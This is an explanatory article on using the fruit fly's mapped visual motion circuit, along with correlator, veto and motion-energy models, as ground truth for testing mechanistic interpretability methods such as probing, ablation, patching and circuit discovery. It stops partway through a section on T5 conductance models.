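# Known biological motion circuits as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

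## What does it mean to check an interpretability method against a known answer?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task. Nobody writes down the steps the network will follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the weights and the activity inside the network as it runs.

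The results of an interpretability method are hard to check because, when a method attributes some behaviour to a dozen components, there is usually no independent account of the mechanism to compare with. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists the lack of accepted evaluation metrics among the field's main problems. One remedy is to test the method on a network whose mechanism researchers already know from other evidence. That known mechanism is the ground truth. The fruit fly is one candidate source of ground truth, because neuroscientists have mapped the circuit that detects visual motion in its brain down to individual cell types and synapses.

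### What the methods look for

Suppose a language model reads that a siege lasted from 1741 to 17-something and has to supply the last two digits. Any sensible answer is above 41. How does the model produce one?

A probe is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to read a variable from the network's internal activity. If a probe can recover the starting year from activity halfway through the network, the year is available there, but this does not show that later parts of the network use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

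Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing the component's contribution and measuring how behaviour changes. The researcher replaces that contribution with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling), and the choice affects the result. Activation patching also inserts a value from another prompt, but chooses the prompt to test what information the activation carries. For example, a researcher can run the model on a prompt about a siege that began in 1702, save one internal activation, and insert it into a run on the same prompt with 1741 as the starting year. If the model now accepts 15 as the last two digits of the end year, that activation carried information about the starting year.

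An effect of this kind shows that a component matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream.

Circuit discovery works on a larger unit. It treats the network as a graph and searches, usually automatically, for a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that produces the behaviour. Testing every connection separately is slow in a big model, so many methods use attribution patching, which estimates from gradients what patching or ablating each one would do. The published circuit for the year task has 235 connections in the form that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

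The last family of methods starts from the observation that single units often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions of activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of features and rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few of them. Many of these features are easier to interpret than single neurons, but Hu and colleagues note that the list is not unique.

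### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotions shown. They had used a standard analysis of the time, without correcting for the number of tests it involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In one of its experiments, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model, well above chance at every layer. As a control, the experiment applied the same probes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model differed from the random copies by a statistically significant margin, although the later layers tended towards a difference. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, so presumably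 enough of each review's wording survives the random layers for a probe to use. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random networks.

Circuit researchers ask for more than plausibility. Their usual score is faithfulness, which measures how well the proposed circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. A common version, which Geng and colleagues use, is

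$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p_M$ is the intact model's distribution over outputs for prompt $x$, and $p_S$ is the distribution after ablating everything outside circuit $S$. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are, so a perfect score is zero.

A score for outputs measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match the model's internal mechanism step by step.

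*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a toy network in which a circuit can be faithful but leave out part of the real mechanism. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is $Y = A \text{ OR } B$. If $B$ is set to zero, the output still equals $X$, so the circuit containing only $A$ is perfectly faithful. The circuit containing only $B$ and the circuit containing both are also perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Forcing $A$ to 1 helps distinguish them. The real network then outputs 1 whatever the input, but the circuit containing only $B$ still predicts $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. When the tests include such interventions on both nodes, only the circuit containing both matches the network. In statistical terms, the interventions make the mechanism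 identifiable, meaning that only one candidate fits the evidence.

The ranking of rival circuits by faithfulness can depend heavily on the ablation method. Geng and colleagues swapped some parts of published language-model circuits for others to make many rivals of equal size. For each pair, they compared the faithfulness scores with the circuits' performance on fresh prompts, which for the year task meant how often the circuit named a later year. On that task, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 4.4% of pairs with resampling ablation and in 53.4% with zero ablation, which is slightly worse than chance. Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining parts, so the score partly reflects how well a circuit happens to work with the replacement values. Performance on fresh prompts was itself measured under resampling ablation, so it cannot by itself show that a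 circuit is the real mechanism. But when the ranking changes this much with the replacement values, it is hard to read the score as a fact about the network alone.

### Function, algorithm and components

"The right answer" can mean three things. The function is which output the network gives for each input. The algorithm is the sequence of steps that computes that output. The components are the units and connections that carry out each step. This division follows the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed for the brain.

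The XOR function, for example, is fully defined by saying that it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute it. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both always give the same output. Knowing which algorithm is used still leaves open which neuron does each step.

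Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places where the network's internal states matched the algorithm's under intervention. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether. So a method could identify the function correctly here without determining which algorithm the network uses or which components implement it.

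These are tiny networks on toy tasks, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem might shrink in larger ones, but some evidence suggests otherwise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures that do the same job in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its title also suggests a milder reading, in which the circuits have different components but share everything that matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested that reading on its own set of circuits and found they were not interchangeable. Some researchers don't mind either way, because they want explanations that predict and control behaviour, and several can do that at once. That is reasonable for someone using an explanation, but someone grading a method needs to say in advance which level the grade is for.

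### Where a known answer can come from

The most direct source of a known answer is a planted circuit, a mechanism that someone builds or trains into a network. The OR network is a minimal example. Whoever wired it knows that both nodes feed the output, and therefore knows the function, the algorithm and the components. Researchers have built larger benchmarks this way, but even there Geng and colleagues found altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness than the planted one. The weakness of planting is that a designed mechanism may be much tidier than the ones training produces.

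Alternatively, one can take an already trained network and measure the effect of every component. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did this with flyvis, a published network with the fly's measured visual wiring, trained to estimate motion in video. The model has 604 classes of connection, each linking one cell type to another. Dhawan intervened on every class in turn and recorded the effect on the output. This gives a complete list to compare with a circuit-discovery method's estimates, without first having to guess the mechanism. The list is exact, but it covers only the effects of single components under one kind of intervention. In the OR network, zeroing either $A$ or $B$ alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other node still passes the input along. An exhaustive table of zero ablations would therefore mark both nodes as irrelevant, even though they make up the whole network, while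 forcing each node to 1 would mark both as relevant.

The third possibility is to use independent biological knowledge. If a network models a real nervous system, biologists may have worked out what the parts of that system do before anyone trained the model. In the fly's motion pathway, the first neurons to prefer one direction over another are the T4 cells, which respond to brightening edges, and the T5 cells, which respond to darkening ones. Researchers can test an interpretability method on flyvis by checking whether it gives the model's T4 and T5 cells matching roles. The expected roles come from experiments on flies, which don't depend on the method being tested.

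The least certain step is applying what biologists know about the fly to the model, because training may have led the network to use the same wiring differently. Similar behaviour doesn't rule this out. Flies show reverse-phi, an illusion in which a pattern that inverts its contrast at each step seems to move backwards. Dhawan found that flyvis models show it under some conditions, and that ordinary image networks without any fly wiring do too. Matching neural recordings is stronger evidence than matching behaviour, but Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, question how far even that can validate one model architecture over another.

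### Neuroscience's version of the problem

Neuroscientists have the same worry about their own tools, which overlap considerably with those above, including decoding variables from neural activity and lesioning or silencing cells. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed trying these tools on artificial networks, where an experimenter can record every unit and change anything. Jonas and Kording (2017) had already tested standard neuroscience analyses on a simulated chip from early home computers as it ran three video games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they reported that the analyses revealed plenty of structure but not how the chip was actually organised. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for only one game. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor"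 would be misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

Lindsay wants a graded record of how each tool does on each network. The lowest grade is for a null or unreadable result. The next is for a result that gives some intuition but nothing to act on, the third is for one clear enough to suggest a new experiment, and the highest is for one whose experiment confirms the insight. In her example, the network classifies handwritten digits despite visual noise, and the tool is demixed principal component analysis, which tries to split the network's activity into parts tied to different task variables. If the tool separates digit identity from noise, the experimenter can delete the noise part and check whether classification improves, as it should if the interpretation is right.

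On one point she argues against using known answers. She says it is better not to know how a test network works, because an analyst who knows the answer can steer towards it and then credit the tool. Hand-picked test cases also favour methods that find the simple kinds of mechanism people already expect. Discovering something nobody had thought of would be much stronger evidence for a method.

The steering worry is serious for methods that depend on human reading, such as labelling features, but less so for an automatic procedure that outputs a ranked list and is scored by a rule fixed beforehand. Follow-up experiments do not remove the need for a known answer. Someone who believed that only $A$ mattered in the OR network could run the obvious confirming experiment, silence $B$, see that the output stayed perfect, and give a false account the top grade. Knowing the wiring makes it easy to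 choose the experiment that exposes the mistake.

Visual motion is a candidate because it provides a known answer without a hand-built network. Its function and the leading proposals for its algorithm can be written as short, explicit formulas. Experimenters can use a computer to draw striped patterns at any speed, direction and contrast, including patterns designed to make rival mechanisms give different outputs. The components are mapped in the fly's connectome, which records which neurons connect to which and with how many synapses. Flyvis takes its connections from that map but learned its remaining 734 parameters, including the strength of every class of connection, through training. Researchers therefore still need a method to find out how the trained network uses the wiring, which preserves a little of the ignorance that Lindsay values.

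## What is the mathematics of motion detection?

A photoreceptor responds to the brightness at one point in the scene. If smooth light and dark stripes drift past that point, the brightness there rises and falls in the same way whether they drift left or right. A snapshot of the whole pattern also looks the same whichever way the stripes are moving. A motion detector therefore needs at least two points and some memory, so that it can compare the brightness at one point now with the brightness at the other a moment ago.

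The comparison also has to be nonlinear. If a detector only delayed the two signals and added them, its average output would depend only on the average brightness at each point, which is the same for both directions. In *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) point out that the simplest term that can distinguish the two directions is a product of two signals. The main models of motion detection differ in how they arrive at that product.

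### The correlator

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed the correlator in 1956 to explain how a weevil turns when the pattern around it moves. The correlator compares the signals at two neighbouring points, one on the left and one on the right. Each signal is the point's contrast, its brightness relative to the average, so it is positive for light and negative for dark.

A pattern moving right passes the left point first. If the detector delays the left signal by about as long as the pattern takes to cross the gap, the two signals line up. The detector then multiplies light signals with light and dark with dark, and the product is positive in both cases. For a pattern moving left, the delay increases the time between the signals, and the average product is smaller.

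One such product is a poor guide to motion, because it also responds when the whole scene brightens and dims without moving. The correlator therefore has a second half, which delays the right signal and multiplies it by the undelayed left one. It subtracts this second product from the first. Flicker drives both halves equally, so it cancels. With a tilde marking a delayed signal, the output is

$$R(t)=\tilde s_L(t)\,s_R(t)-\tilde s_R(t)\,s_L(t)$$

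Some versions also filter the undelayed signals. For example, *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability* uses the time derivative of the delay filter for this.

The standard test pattern is a sine grating, whose brightness varies smoothly across space with wavelength $\lambda$, in degrees of visual angle. Let it drift right so that $f$ cycles pass each point per second, and write $\omega=2\pi f$. The two points are $\Delta\varphi$ degrees apart and the contrast signal has amplitude $I$. The right point receives the same signal as the left one, but later in the cycle by a phase $\theta$:

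$$s_L=I\sin(\omega t),\qquad s_R=I\sin(\omega t-\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi\Delta\varphi}{\lambda}$$

For the delay, take a first-order low-pass filter with time constant $\tau$. This is a filter whose output follows its input sluggishly, covering about 63% of a sudden change after $\tau$ seconds. It shrinks a sine wave by a factor $g=1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}$ and shifts it later by a phase $\psi=\arctan(\omega\tau)$. The identity $\sin a\sin b=\tfrac12[\cos(a-b)-\cos(a+b)]$ then gives the two products:

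$$\tilde s_L s_R=\tfrac12 gI^2\big[\cos(\theta-\psi)-\cos(2\omega t-\theta-\psi)\big]$$

$$\tilde s_R s_L=\tfrac12 gI^2\big[\cos(\theta+\psi)-\cos(2\omega t-\theta-\psi)\big]$$

The part that oscillates in time is the same in both, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is $gI^2\sin\theta\sin\psi$. Since $\sin\psi=g\omega\tau$, this becomes

$$R=I^2\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\Delta\varphi}{\lambda}\right)\frac{\omega\tau}{1+\omega^2\tau^2}$$

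If a grating drifts left, $\theta$ is negative, so $R$ changes sign but keeps the same size. Less regular patterns make the output fluctuate, but its average over time or over many detectors indicates the direction.

If two points are 5° apart and the grating has a period of 30°, the phase $\theta$ is 60° and the spatial factor is 0.87. With a time constant of 50 milliseconds, $\omega\tau$ is 0.31 at 1 Hz and the temporal factor is 0.29, which gives $R=0.25\,I^2$. The temporal factor reaches its maximum of one half when $\omega\tau=1$, at about 3.2 Hz, where $R$ is $0.43\,I^2$. At 10 Hz, $R$ is back down to $0.25\,I^2$.

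Biologists also do this calculation in reverse. *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips* uses the same expression, with an extra term for the blur of the insect's optics, to estimate the time constant, which its experiments could not measure. The thrips turned most strongly at about 3.3 to 3.7 Hz, which corresponds to a time constant of roughly 43 to 48 milliseconds.

### Where the correlator goes wrong

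The response is zero when the grating's wavelength is twice the spacing of the points (10° in the example), because $\theta$ is then half a cycle. Between 10° and 5°, the spatial factor is negative, so the response has the wrong sign. For an 8° grating, $\theta$ is 225° and the spatial factor is −0.71, so a grating drifting right at the best frequency gives $-0.35\,I^2$, which would normally indicate leftward motion.

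This error comes from sampling at only two points, not from the multiplication. A lag of 225° is the same as a lead of 135°, so the two points receive exactly the signals that a 13.3° grating drifting left would produce. No detector restricted to those two points could tell the gratings apart. The error is useful for testing explanations of a network. The explanation "this unit is a correlator with inputs 5° apart" predicts a reversal at 8°, whereas "this unit detects rightward motion" does not.

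The correlator also measures speed poorly. Its response to the 30° grating peaks at 95° per second, but its response to a 60° grating peaks at 191° per second, because the peak depends on how frequently stripes pass each point. Even for a single grating, speeds of 30° and about 300° per second both produce a response of $0.25\,I^2$. Doubling the contrast quadruples the output even if the speed stays the same. Clark and Fitzgerald add that correlators may track speed better in natural images, which contain many wavelengths.

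This fixed best frequency is one of the model's key predictions, and *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla* recounts how researchers took it as evidence for correlators in flies. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simple temporal filter attached to a single photoreceptor would also prefer the same frequency at every wavelength, yet couldn't detect motion. The same paper reports fixed peaks, at 8 Hz or above, in cells at an earlier stage of the visual pathway.

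A fixed best frequency counts against a gradient detector, which divides the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space. Contrast cancels out of that ratio, leaving the speed. But the ratio becomes unstable when the brightness barely changes across space and the measurements are noisy. In theory, the best detector resembles a gradient detector when the signal is strong relative to the noise, and a correlator when it is weak. Haag, Denk and Borst (2004), in *Fly motion vision is based on Reichardt detectors*, tested whether flies switch between the two and found that they behave like correlators whether the signal is strong or weak.

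The parts of a detector can be tuned differently from the whole, as *Invisible noise obscures visible signal in insect motion detection* notes for detectors of this family. In the worked example, the delay filter passes slow signals best and weakens faster ones, but the detector containing it responds most at 3.2 Hz and not at all to a stationary pattern. A researcher who measured only the filter's preferred frequency, even correctly, would guess wrong about what the detector computes.

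### A veto instead of a multiplication

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, proposed a different arrangement. In a version that prefers rightward motion, the left point excites the cell and the right point inhibits it after a delay. A pattern moving left reaches the right point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives together with the excitation and blocks it. If the pattern moves right, the excitation gets through before the inhibition arrives.

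According to *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (Haag, Arenz and colleagues), one model amplifies signals in the preferred direction, the other cancels signals in the opposite direction, and neither explains fly motion vision perfectly on its own. *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection* (Takemura, Nern and colleagues, 2017) points out that the veto needs two inputs with opposite effects on the cell, so evidence about which neurotransmitter each input cell releases can count for or against it.

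There seems to be no multiplication here, but a little algebra brings it out. The cell's output is some function $N$ of excitation minus delayed inhibition, $u=s_L-\tilde s_R$, where $N$ passes positive values and blocks negative ones. Near zero, a smooth version of such a curve is roughly $N(u)\approx au+bu^2$, with $b$ positive. The squared part is

$$b\,(s_L-\tilde s_R)^2=b\,(s_L^2+\tilde s_R^2-2\,\tilde s_R s_L)$$

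The averages of $au$ and the two squares don't depend on direction. Only the average of the last term does. That term is the product that the correlator subtracts, so at this level of approximation the veto detector is half of a correlator.

The approximation is good for weak signals and gets worse for strong ones. But many other nonlinear curves would yield the same kind of product, and Clark and Fitzgerald think this helps explain why the correlator has fitted so much data from so many animals. For the same reason, if a correlator fits a trained network's responses well, that is fairly weak evidence that the network multiplies anything. Networks usually consist of weighted sums and simple curves, as does the veto detector.

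### Motion as a slant

*Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) represents motion on a plot with position on one axis and time on the other. A stationary bar appears as a strip parallel to the time axis, and a moving bar appears as a slanted strip whose angle gives its speed. Detecting motion is then the same problem as detecting a tilted line in an ordinary image.

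A filter for detecting motion assigns a positive or negative weight to each combination of position and time, and adds up the weighted brightness. The easiest kind to build applies one pattern of weights across space and then one pattern across time. The resulting weights form a checkerboard, which has no slant, so the filter responds equally to both directions of motion. Making a slanted filter requires adding at least two of these filters, with suitable offsets in space and time. With only two, the slant is approximate unless the designer chooses them carefully.

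The output of a slanted filter swings between positive and negative as a grating drifts through it, and dark and light bars give opposite responses. To get a steady signal that is the same for dark and light bars, Adelson and Bergen added a second filter with the same slant but a quarter of a cycle out of step. If one output follows a sine, the other follows a cosine, and since $\sin^2+\cos^2=1$, the sum of their squares is constant. They call this sum motion energy. A full detector subtracts the energy for leftward motion from the energy for rightward motion. The result is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion and zero for a stationary pattern.

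This sounds quite unlike a correlator. It has no delay line matched to a travelling pattern and no multiplication of one point by another.

### How the two models give the same output

Let $A$ be the undelayed signal from the right point and $A'$ its delayed version, and let $B$ and $B'$ be the corresponding signals from the left point. The correlator's output is $AB'-A'B$. More generally, $A$ and $B$ can come from any two spatial filters, and the prime marks the slower of any two temporal filters.

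An energy model can use the same four signals. Its two filters for rightward motion are $A+B'$ and $A'-B$, and its two for leftward motion are $A-B'$ and $A'+B$. Squaring and adding each pair gives

$$E_{\text{right}}=(A+B')^2+(A'-B)^2=A^2+A'^2+B^2+B'^2+2(AB'-A'B)$$

$$E_{\text{left}}=(A-B')^2+(A'+B)^2=A^2+A'^2+B^2+B'^2-2(AB'-A'B)$$

The squares cancel in the subtraction:

$$E_{\text{right}}-E_{\text{left}}=4\,(AB'-A'B)$$

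Apart from the factor of four, this is the correlator. The result doesn't depend on the stimulus being a grating: it holds at every moment for any pattern whatever. (Some papers write the bracket with the opposite sign, which only changes the direction that counts as positive.)

Inside, the two models remain different. The values below are averages for the worked example at its best frequency, in units of $I^2$.

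| Stage | Grating drifts right | Grating drifts left |
|---|---|---|
| Correlator: the product $AB'$ | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Correlator: final output | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Energy model: rightward energy | 2.37 | 0.63 |
| Energy model: final output | 1.73 | −1.73 |

The rightward energy is positive for both directions of motion but larger for rightward motion. It would be zero for leftward motion if the filters were exactly a quarter of a cycle apart in both space and time. The correlator's product changes sign with direction even before the subtraction. Adelson and Bergen warn against reading its two products as a rightward signal and a leftward signal, because each product already mixes the two directions.

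The energy model exactly matches a single correlator only if each of its slanted filters is the sum of just two of the simple checkerboard filters. If a slanted filter combines three or more, no single correlator can reproduce the output, though Clark and Fitzgerald note that a sum of several correlators always can.

When the two models match exactly, no experiment on inputs and final outputs can separate them, which matters for testing interpretability methods. Suppose a researcher plants an energy model in a network, and a method identifies it as a correlator. This answer is fully correct at the level of function, because it predicts the network's output for every possible video. It is wrong about the steps inside, because the network contains units that carry rightward and leftward energy and a correlator has none. It could still score well on components if it named the units that carry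 the delayed signals, which both models need. A single grade of right or wrong would hide these differences, so a benchmark's designers have to specify which level it scores.

Clark and Fitzgerald use "algorithm" to mean a mathematical summary that only has to approximate the circuit's output, and they put the processing steps on a separate, lower level. In their sense, the correlator could be the right algorithm for a circuit that computes motion energy, but it would be a wrong answer on a benchmark that grades the sequence of steps.

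### Why reversing the contrast reverses the motion

The correlator directly predicts reverse-phi, the apparent backward motion of a pattern that swaps light for dark at each step. In a simple example, a random pattern of light and dark bars, with contrasts of +1 and −1, moves right at each step by the distance between the detector's two points. The detector's delay is simplified to a pure delay equal to the time between steps.

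Without the contrast swap, the right point now has the same value that the left point had one step ago. The first product is therefore either $(+1)(+1)$ or $(-1)(-1)$, both of which equal +1. The second product compares two unrelated bars and averages zero, so the output averages +1. With the swap, the right point has the opposite of the left point's earlier value. The first product is always −1, the second still averages zero, and the output averages −1.

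The energy model's output is the same expression, so it reverses too. Adelson and Bergen show why in their space-time plots, where the contrast-swapping pattern has visibly more leftward than rightward slant. Swapping light and dark shifts a sine grating by half a cycle, so a grating with a 30° period that steps 5° right and swaps its contrast has moved 20° right, which looks identical to moving 10° left.

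Reverse-phi therefore doesn't distinguish the correlator from the energy model. It is evidence against detectors that match an edge from one frame to the next, regardless of which side is lighter, and measure how far it has moved, because those would signal rightward motion.

Reverse-phi doesn't show that light and dark signals are multiplied together either, because the response also reverses when they are processed separately. Suppose one correlator handles only light bars and another only dark bars, so that each receives 1 for its own kind of bar and 0 for the other. In the ordinary moving pattern, the light detector's first product is 1 half the time and its second is 1 a quarter of the time by chance, so the average difference is +¼. With the contrast swap, each light bar turns dark as it moves right, so the first product is always 0. The second is still 1 a quarter of the time, which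 makes the average difference −¼. Adding the dark detector gives +½ for ordinary motion and −½ for reverse-phi, half the size of the earlier responses.

### Which experiments separate the models

*Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly* describes an experiment that does distinguish a detector that multiplies signals of either sign from a pair of separate light and dark detectors. In ordinary reverse-phi the contrast swaps at every step, which ties the rate of flicker to the rate of motion. The experimenters varied the two rates independently and measured how 11 flies turned. At some combinations of rates, the flies turned in the positive direction. The separate detectors reproduced this response, but the full multiplier does not predict it. Tuthill and colleagues (2011) had already found that flies respond to reverse-phi much as the standard correlator model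 predicts, except at high flicker rates, where the response flips and the model does not explain why.

Other stimuli test whether a detector relies only on products of two signals. Natural scenes have a few very bright points and many slightly dark ones. Because of that asymmetry, products of three signals, taken from different places and times, also carry information about motion. Humans, monkeys, fish and flies all respond to such triplet patterns, according to Clark and Fitzgerald. If an experimenter removes all pairwise correlations and leaves only triplets, the outputs of the correlator and the energy model both average zero, so a detector that still signals a direction must use more than products of two signals. Some extended correlators with a different nonlinearity can detect motion in these stimuli, and one trained to estimate motion in natural scenes developed triplet responses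 like those of flies.

Flashing two points in sequence can distinguish amplification from a veto. The test compares the response to the pair with the sum of the responses to each flash alone. In a detector with a single multiplication, the response exceeds the sum when the flashes come in the preferred order and equals it in the reverse order. In a veto detector, the response equals the sum in the preferred order and falls below it in the reverse order. Because the full correlator includes a subtraction, its response exceeds the sum in one order and falls below it by the same amount in the other.

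A single flash produces no response at the final stage of either the correlator or the matching energy model. The flash drives both spatial filters with the same time course, and their responses differ only in strength, so $AB'$ and $A'B$ are equal and cancel. One stage earlier, the energy model's rightward unit does respond to the flash, because it adds squares, which are never negative and so cannot cancel.

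Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, used this difference to test cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed 16 adjacent bars, each switching at random between dark, medium and light every 16 milliseconds. From each cell's firing, they estimated its response to each single bar and how much its response to each pair of bars deviated from the sum of its responses to the two bars alone. They plotted this deviation against the distance and time between the bars. The plot should be a checkerboard for the correlator, with equal gains and losses for the two directions, and a slanted ridge of gains with a band of losses on either side for a unit that computes energy in one direction.

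Five of the seven cells they studied in detail were direction-selective, and all five showed the slant. The cell they compared with the models stage by stage matched the one-directional energy unit on both tests, but it matched no stage of the correlator. Neither test could have distinguished the models if they had recorded from a cell at the final stage, after the subtraction.

The energy model did not fit perfectly. One of the five cells lacked the extra response to two bars at the same place and time that squaring predicts, perhaps because strong signals saturated the cell. The example cell responded to single bars over a wider area than one energy unit covers, and Emerson and colleagues needed at least four overlapping units to account for this. The energy model therefore described the parts that the cell pooled rather than the whole cell.

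## How well is the fly's motion circuit known?

T4 and T5 are the first direction-selective cells in the fruit fly's visual system. Researchers know which cells send them the signals they compare to detect motion, and where those cells connect, but still disagree about how T4 and T5 combine the signals.

### From the eye to T4 and T5

The fly's compound eye is a grid of lenses. The visual areas behind it repeat that grid as columns of cells, each processing one point in the scene. Photoreceptors pass their signals to relay cells called L1, L2 and L3. L1 feeds the channel for brightening, while L2 and L3 mainly feed the channel for darkening. Other relay cells, such as Mi1 and Tm9, then carry the signals to T4 and T5. These relay cells are named for their anatomy rather than their function.

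T4 and T5 cells collect most of their inputs on a dendrite, a branching fibre that reaches across several columns. In *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain*, Shinomiya, Huang and colleagues (2019) mapped the inputs to both cell types in one fly and found three clusters of inputs along the dendrite, roughly one column apart. Motion in the cell's preferred direction first reaches the points in the visual field that feed the dendrite's tip, and last reaches those that feed its base.

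| Position on the dendrite | Inputs to T4 (brightening) | Inputs to T5 (darkening) |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Mi9 (glutamate) | Tm9 (acetylcholine) |
| Middle | Mi1, Tm3 (acetylcholine) | Tm1, Tm2, Tm4 (acetylcholine) |
| Base | Mi4, C3, CT1 (GABA) | CT1 (GABA) |

The brackets give the neurotransmitter each cell releases. Acetylcholine usually excites the receiving cell and GABA usually inhibits it. Glutamate can do either in flies, depending on the receptor.

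Two of these inputs are unusual. Mi9, which gets its signal from L3, is active in the dark even though it belongs to the brightening channel. CT1 is a single giant neuron that reaches every column and makes about 15 synapses onto T4 cells and 60 onto T5 cells in each. The fibres between its terminals are very thin and much longer than they need to be. Shinomiya and colleagues calculate that this could let each terminal act locally, so the cell may not average over the whole scene despite its size.

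### Where the evidence comes from

The list of inputs to T4 comes from electron microscopy. Takemura and colleagues imaged a block of brain containing seven columns and spent about 10,000 person-hours marking synapses and correcting a computer's tracing of the neurons. Eight cell types supplied more than 96% of the synapses onto T4. Mi1 supplied 35%, Tm3 16%, Mi9 13% and Mi4 6%. These shares indicate influence only roughly, because comparing them assumes that every synapse has the same effect. A separate experiment identified the neurotransmitters by using antibodies to stain the cells that make or package each one.

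A wiring map also doesn't show the timing of cells' responses, so researchers measure it in living flies. They use either calcium imaging, which tracks calcium in many cells at once with a fluorescent indicator, or an electrode that measures one cell's voltage directly. Calcium recordings that Shinomiya and colleagues cite show slow, sustained responses in Mi4, Mi9 and Tm9, and faster ones in the cells that contact the middle of the dendrite. This difference in speed supplies the delay that every model needs. CT1's timing was still unknown when they wrote.

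Recordings also show where direction selectivity begins. The relay cells upstream of T4 and T5 respond about equally to all directions, according to the review *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*. To test whether T4 and T5 cells get their selectivity by inhibiting one another, Haag and colleagues blocked the output of all of them with a toxin. The cells remained just as selective, which suggests that the selectivity arises in their own dendrites.

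Silencing a cell type in a fly is like ablating part of a model. Takemura and colleagues report that flies with Mi1 blocked cannot see bright edges move, whereas flies with Tm3 blocked fail to see the motion only when the edges move fast. In the darkening channel, silencing experiments suggest that Tm9 contributes more than Tm1 and Tm2 combined.

Silencing can also identify cells that are missing from the table above. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reports that silencing a feedback neuron called C2 makes both T4 and T5 less direction-selective. The connectome studies don't list C2 as a direct input to either cell, so it presumably acts earlier in the pathway. If an interpretability method identified C2 as important in a model of the fly, scoring it against only the direct inputs would wrongly count that as an error.

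### Enhancement or suppression?

Calcium imaging has shown that T4 and T5 enhance responses to motion in their preferred direction, as a correlator does, and suppress responses to motion in the opposite direction, as a veto does. This led to a three-armed model in which a slow signal on one side amplifies a fast central signal and a slow signal on the other side suppresses it. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* assigns these roles in T4 to Mi1 and Tm3 in the centre, Mi9 on the amplifying side and Mi4 on the suppressing side. The cells' positions and speeds fit these roles. The paper predicts that blocking Mi9 would abolish the enhancement and blocking Mi4 would abolish the suppression.

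Voltage recordings gave a different result. In *Simple integration of fast excitation and offset, delayed inhibition computes directional selectivity* (2018), Gruntman, Romani and Reiser concluded that T4 cells become selective by suppressing their response to motion opposite to their preferred direction. They then recorded from 17 T5 cells for *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* (2019), flashing dark bars at different positions, singly and in pairs, to tell enhancement from suppression.

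On the side of the receptive field that preferred motion reaches first, the T5 cells responded equally whether the two bars flashed in the preferred or the non-preferred order. On the other side, where the recordings showed slow inhibition, the response to the non-preferred order was well below the sum of the responses to each bar alone. The response to the preferred order never exceeded that sum, whether the bars were 4.5° or 9° wide and whether each flash lasted 40 or 160 milliseconds. The 9° bars matter because an earlier calcium study had found enhancement in T5 only with stimuli larger than 6°.

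Gruntman and colleagues explain the suppression with a conductance model, which treats the cell as a simple electrical circuit. Each set of open channels pulls the cell's voltage towards a target value $E$, with a strength given by its conductance $g$. If charging delays are ignored, the voltage is the weighted average of the targets:

$$V=\frac{\sum_k g_kE_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

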